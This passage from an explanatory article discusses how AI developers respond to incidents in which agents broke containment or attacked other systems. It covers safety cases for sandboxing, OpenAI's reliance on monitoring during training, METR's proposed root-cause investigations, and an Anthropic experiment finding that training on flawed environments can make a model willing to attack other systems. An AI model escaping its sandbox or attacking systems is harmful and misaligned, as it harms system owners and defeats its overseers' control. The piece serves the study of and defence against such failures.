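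A safety case suits the problem in step 5 because it has to state why a safeguard should work. For example, it might argue that the agent has no network connection and that the developer's strongest model failed in a thousand attempts to create one. Engineers can check that argument again when the next model arrives, whereas "the sandbox has never failed" only records past results. Combining the three kinds of protection also reduces the need to be certain of the diagnosis, provided that no single fault can disable them all.

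By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. It wrote that the July attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. The cause of a failure therefore matters more as a model approaches release, because some of the barriers that made the cause unimportant are gone.

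### METR's proposal for finding root causes

METR has called for independent investigations into what "motives" lay behind the worst incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The Decoder lists more specific questions, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, which a new sandbox's success in containing an agent would not show.

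A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. This fits the practical reply, since a company can close the known gap on the first day and decide on retraining or wider release once investigators know more. Anthropic has accepted an arrangement of this kind, giving METR an initial eight weeks to study its four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees who may share confidential information.

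For the most thorough investigations, METR proposes removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did the reverse in its experiment with the 80 flawed environments, adding a suspected cause, and found that such training can make a model willing to attack other systems. If a model has already attacked other systems, retraining it without the flawed environments and then repeating the incident would show whether they were needed to produce the behaviour in that case.
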